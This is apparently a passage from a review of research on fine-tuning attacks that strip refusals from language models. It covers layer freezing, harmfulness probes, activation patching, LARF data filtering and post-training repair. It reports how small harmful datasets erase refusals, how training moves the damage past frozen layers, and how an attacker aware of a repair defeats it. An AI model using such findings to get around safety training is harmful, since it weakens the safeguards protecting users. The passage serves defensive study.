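Freezing the same layers also gave partial protection when the training data was harmless. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat to handle images, after filtering out unsafe text and pictures. In their main experiment, the share of harmful text requests that the model answered rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. In a separate test of freezing, the share was 58.6% with nothing frozen, 41.3% with layers 6–14 frozen and 61.6–65.3% with other layers frozen, so the choice of layers evidently mattered.

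### What a probe could still read after harmful training

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six aligned models from four families, mostly with low-rank adapters, on between 5 and 100 harmful requests with compliant replies. They repeated each run three times. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with no layers frozen, they refused at most 6%.

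The team fitted linear probes to the last token's state at four depths of each original model, then applied them unchanged to the damaged version. The 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts came from the same collection. Across 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier that used only word statistics scored 0.834 to 0.846, and the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 combinations.

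These scores are somewhat inflated because the team tested the probes on the same prompts it had fitted them to. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the word-based classifier, so their advantage was very small at the lower end.

With their original thresholds, the probes were at most 60% accurate in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell furthest where the scores had shifted most. On Llama, resetting the thresholds using only harmless prompts raised average accuracy on new prompts from 60% to 71%. Since the reset probes flagged 4% to 9% of harmless prompts, an accuracy of 71% means they caught only about half of the harmful ones. The reset also made the probe slightly worse on a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

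The harmful training changed refusal far more than it changed the ranking of prompts, which agrees with the fine-tuning result of Zhao and colleagues. Results from base models help explain the difference. New probes on three base models reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 on their aligned versions. Most of the information these probes use was therefore present before the models learned to refuse, so finding it intact after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model still refuses.

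### Copying clean states into the damaged model

To find where the damage affected refusal, Lee and colleagues copied internal states from the original model into the damaged one:

1. They gave both models the same harmful request.
2. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's states with the original model's states for every token of the request.
3. The damaged model's remaining layers then processed the copied states. The team repeated the replacement for each new token of the reply.
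4. They counted refusals over a set of requests and repeated the procedure at other layers.

On Llama-3.1-8B, copying at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests, copying at layer 15 on 77% to 91%, and copying at layer 18 on at least 90%. The team numbers layers from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth. They define the transition depth as the first measured layer at which copying restores at least half of the refusals that copying at the last layer restores. The transition depth was also fairly consistent between training runs in the other models.

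Inserting unfamiliar states might also make a model refuse simply by disrupting it. To check this, the team copied in states that the original model had computed for a different prompt. Llama refused at most 10% of the time when that prompt was harmless. When it was another harmful request, Llama refused about half the time with copying at layers 18 and 23, and 90% to 95% of the time at layer 27. By layer 27, the copied states evidently carried a tendency to refuse that didn't depend on the details of the request.

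Copying clean states in at layer 15 replaces everything that layers 0 to 15 have computed but keeps the attacker's changes to layers 16 to 31. Refusal returned, so the changes to the later layers were not enough to prevent it when those layers received clean states. This suggests protecting the early layers, because if an attacker couldn't alter them, the later layers would always receive clean states.

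### Why freezing up to that depth failed

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the transition depth they had estimated for each model and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates were between 0% and 3%, about the same as with no layers frozen.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of refusal is a × b, where a represents the early layers and b the late ones, and the model refuses when the product exceeds 0.5. Both a and b start at 1. An attack that reduces a to 0.2 stops the refusal, and copying back the original a restores it because b is still 1. If the defender freezes a, training can reduce b to 0.2 instead. The copying experiment tests late layers from an attack that could also change the early ones, but the same training objective produces different late layers when the early ones are frozen.

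The team repeated the copying experiment after freezing different numbers of layers in Llama, and found that the damage had moved.

| Layers frozen during the attack | Layer at which copying restored refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

With layers 0–5 frozen, the original site could still change, and the transition stayed there. Once the frozen region included layer 15, the transition moved up by about twelve layers. In the other five models, the transition after freezing was two to nine layers above the frozen region.

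Copying states in the opposite direction confirmed the new location. The team took layer 28 states from the model that was attacked with layers 0–17 frozen and inserted them into the original Llama, whose refusal rate fell from at least 93% to zero. Inserting states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the refusal rate at 78% to 85%.

### The matched control and the second judge

Freezing 18 of 32 layers might weaken an attack just by leaving fewer weights to train, so Lee and colleagues ran a control in which they froze the same number of layers at the other end of each network. Refusal rates were again close to zero, at most 7%. By this measure, neither the number of frozen layers nor their position gave useful protection when the attack used 100 examples.

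This measure counts a reply as a refusal only if it is coherent and contains an explicit phrase such as "I can't". The team also used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether each reply was unsafe, and the position of the frozen layers did affect those results. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe after training on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Layers frozen | Unsafe with nothing frozen | Unsafe with these layers frozen | Unsafe with as many frozen at the other end |
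|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 88–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 88–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The two judges' results differ because many replies neither refused nor helped. These rose from 7% of replies with nothing frozen to 30% with the early layers frozen. Nearly all of them were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, one model repeated the request and added that this was illegal and unethical. A refusal rate near zero therefore overstates the defence's failure. But on most models, more than half of the replies were still unsafe.

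### Testing the published safety layers

The frozen regions in these experiments start at layer 0, whereas SPPFT freezes a band in the middle. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues published. They again used 100 harmful examples and, as in SPPFT, fully fine-tuned the other layers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused. All four had refused at least 93% before training.

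| Model | Safety layers | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | As many layers frozen higher up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Gemma may have gained a little, but in one of its three runs the control did better than the published layers. These results show that protection against training that weakens refusals incidentally doesn't necessarily extend to training that directly rewards compliance with harmful requests. They don't overturn the earlier results on ordinary and backdoor data.

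Freezing a different band of middle layers would probably not have helped, because fine-tuning can weaken refusal by changing the first four layers alone. When only those layers could change, refusal fell to between 0% and 32% in all six main models, and at least half of the replies were unsafe.

Training only the last layer had mixed results. Four of the six models refused at most 13% of harmful requests, while OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73% and OLMo-2-13B 90% to 96%. Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused explicitly, but at most 3% of its replies were unsafe, so its one trainable layer had mainly learned to stop using refusal phrases. A provider would have to check how much a customer can still teach a model with so few trainable layers, since training only the last five layers taught the model little in the earlier work on multimodal models.

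### Protection against a few harmful examples

The freeze worked much better when there was less harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama with layers 0–17 frozen refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% with nothing frozen and 16% to 24% in the matched control. Llama was still protected at ten examples but not at 25. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only some. Freezing layers at either end worked about equally well on Yi, so the location of the safety-related layers can't explain the benefit in that model.

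A provider is more likely to receive a mixture of useful and harmful examples than a purely harmful set. Lee and colleagues tested such a mixture on Llama, with 100 training examples in total, and again measured refusals.

| Harmful share of the 100 examples | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | As many layers frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
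| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, freezing the early layers was an effective defence. Llama Guard's results supported this: it classified 8% to 16% of replies as unsafe, compared with 78% to 94% with no layers frozen. The model also learned most of its intended task. Its loss on reference answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, slightly worse than the 1.44 to 1.53 it reached with no layers frozen.

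This could protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not a provider whose customer chooses how many to include. It is also unclear whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters. Five per cent of 100 is five examples, and five were also safe without any harmless data. In a set of 10,000, the same share would be 500, far more than the team tested.

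### Filtering data and repairing models

A located layer can also help a provider inspect the training data before using it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, introduced LARF, a method for finding harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. They strengthened and weakened each layer's weights by 10% and 20%, and counted refusals on harmless but alarming prompts. A layer's sensitivity is

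k = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α

where α is the size of the change, 0.1 or 0.2. They used the larger of the two values of k for each layer and chose the layer where it was highest. This was the 13th layer in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (both 8B) and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. They searched only from the 11th layer upwards, on the assumption that earlier layers lack safety awareness, although the safety layers published for Llama-3-8B begin at layer 6.

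LARF then reads the chosen layer's state, r, at the end of each training example, and compares it with two averages. One comes from harmful requests with compliant replies, and the other from the same requests with refusals:

score = cos(r, average compliant state) − cos(r, average refusal state)

An example with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 would score 0.3, and one with the cosines swapped would score −0.3. A high score marks an example as likely to weaken refusals, even if its text is harmless.

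To check the scores, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on different sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples. Before training, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 3.5%. It rose to 39% after training on the examples LARF rated most damaging and to 18.5% after training on random ones, and fell to 0% after training on those LARF rated safest. On Llama 3, selecting by the 13th layer found more damaging examples than any other layer from the 11th to the 31st.

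Removing the flagged examples from practical datasets helped less. The table compares LARF with a random baseline on DirectHarm4, another collection of harmful requests.

| Training data | Model | Attack success, random baseline | Attack success, LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 3 | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Code | Llama 3.1 | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Code | Qwen2.5 | 37.5% | 31.5% |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 | 29.3% | 28.8% |
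| Medical questions | Llama 3.1 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5 | 25.8% | 20.5% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3 | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Filtering hardly changed performance on the tasks themselves, but many harmful requests still succeeded. LARF requires less of its layer than SPPFT does, because the layer only has to help identify damaging examples in the original model, not preserve refusals while the other layers change.

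Other methods repair the model after training. *SLDR* (2026) corrects a few sensitive layers, and only under certain conditions. It separates layers that increase refusals when strengthened from layers that reduce them. LARF's formula would not select the second kind, because their k is negative.

Lee and colleagues tested a repair that removes the two largest components of the change to each weight matrix, instead of targeting particular layers. It brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% on four models. Like freezing, though, it did not work equally well against every kind of training. On Llama, with adapters on more of the weights, average refusal after the repair was 85% following one pass through the harmful data and 34% following eight. An attacker who knew about the repair reduced refusal to zero.

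### Reading a judgment and defending a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm, connect that judgment to refusing, and carry the result through the remaining layers to the first words of the reply. Freezing the layers up to the point where a probe can read the judgment protects the first step, but an attacker can still break a later one.

Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction from only the final layer of undamaged models, and the models stopped refusing. Refusal therefore still depended on that direction just before the output, however early the model had detected the harm. The copying experiment is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that clean states at a certain depth can restore refusal. But it tested only one damaged model, and a defence has to work for every model an attacker could produce by changing the unfrozen weights.

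A similar problem arises in editing facts. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer to edit was not the one that causal tracing identified as holding the fact. Their own evidence against freezing is limited to one harmful dataset and at most 100 examples, and Llama is the only model on which they mapped in detail how the damage moved. A larger harmful dataset would presumably make defence harder, but a different training objective could move the damage elsewhere.

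If the embeddings and every layer up to 17 are frozen, fine-tuning cannot change the states that layer 17 computes for a given prompt. A harmfulness probe on that layer would give the same scores as before and could keep the same threshold, even if the model no longer refused anything. A company that hosts customers' fine-tuned models could use such a probe to block harmful prompts, though the probe would have the same error rate and weakness to jailbreaks as before. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer could leave the probe out.
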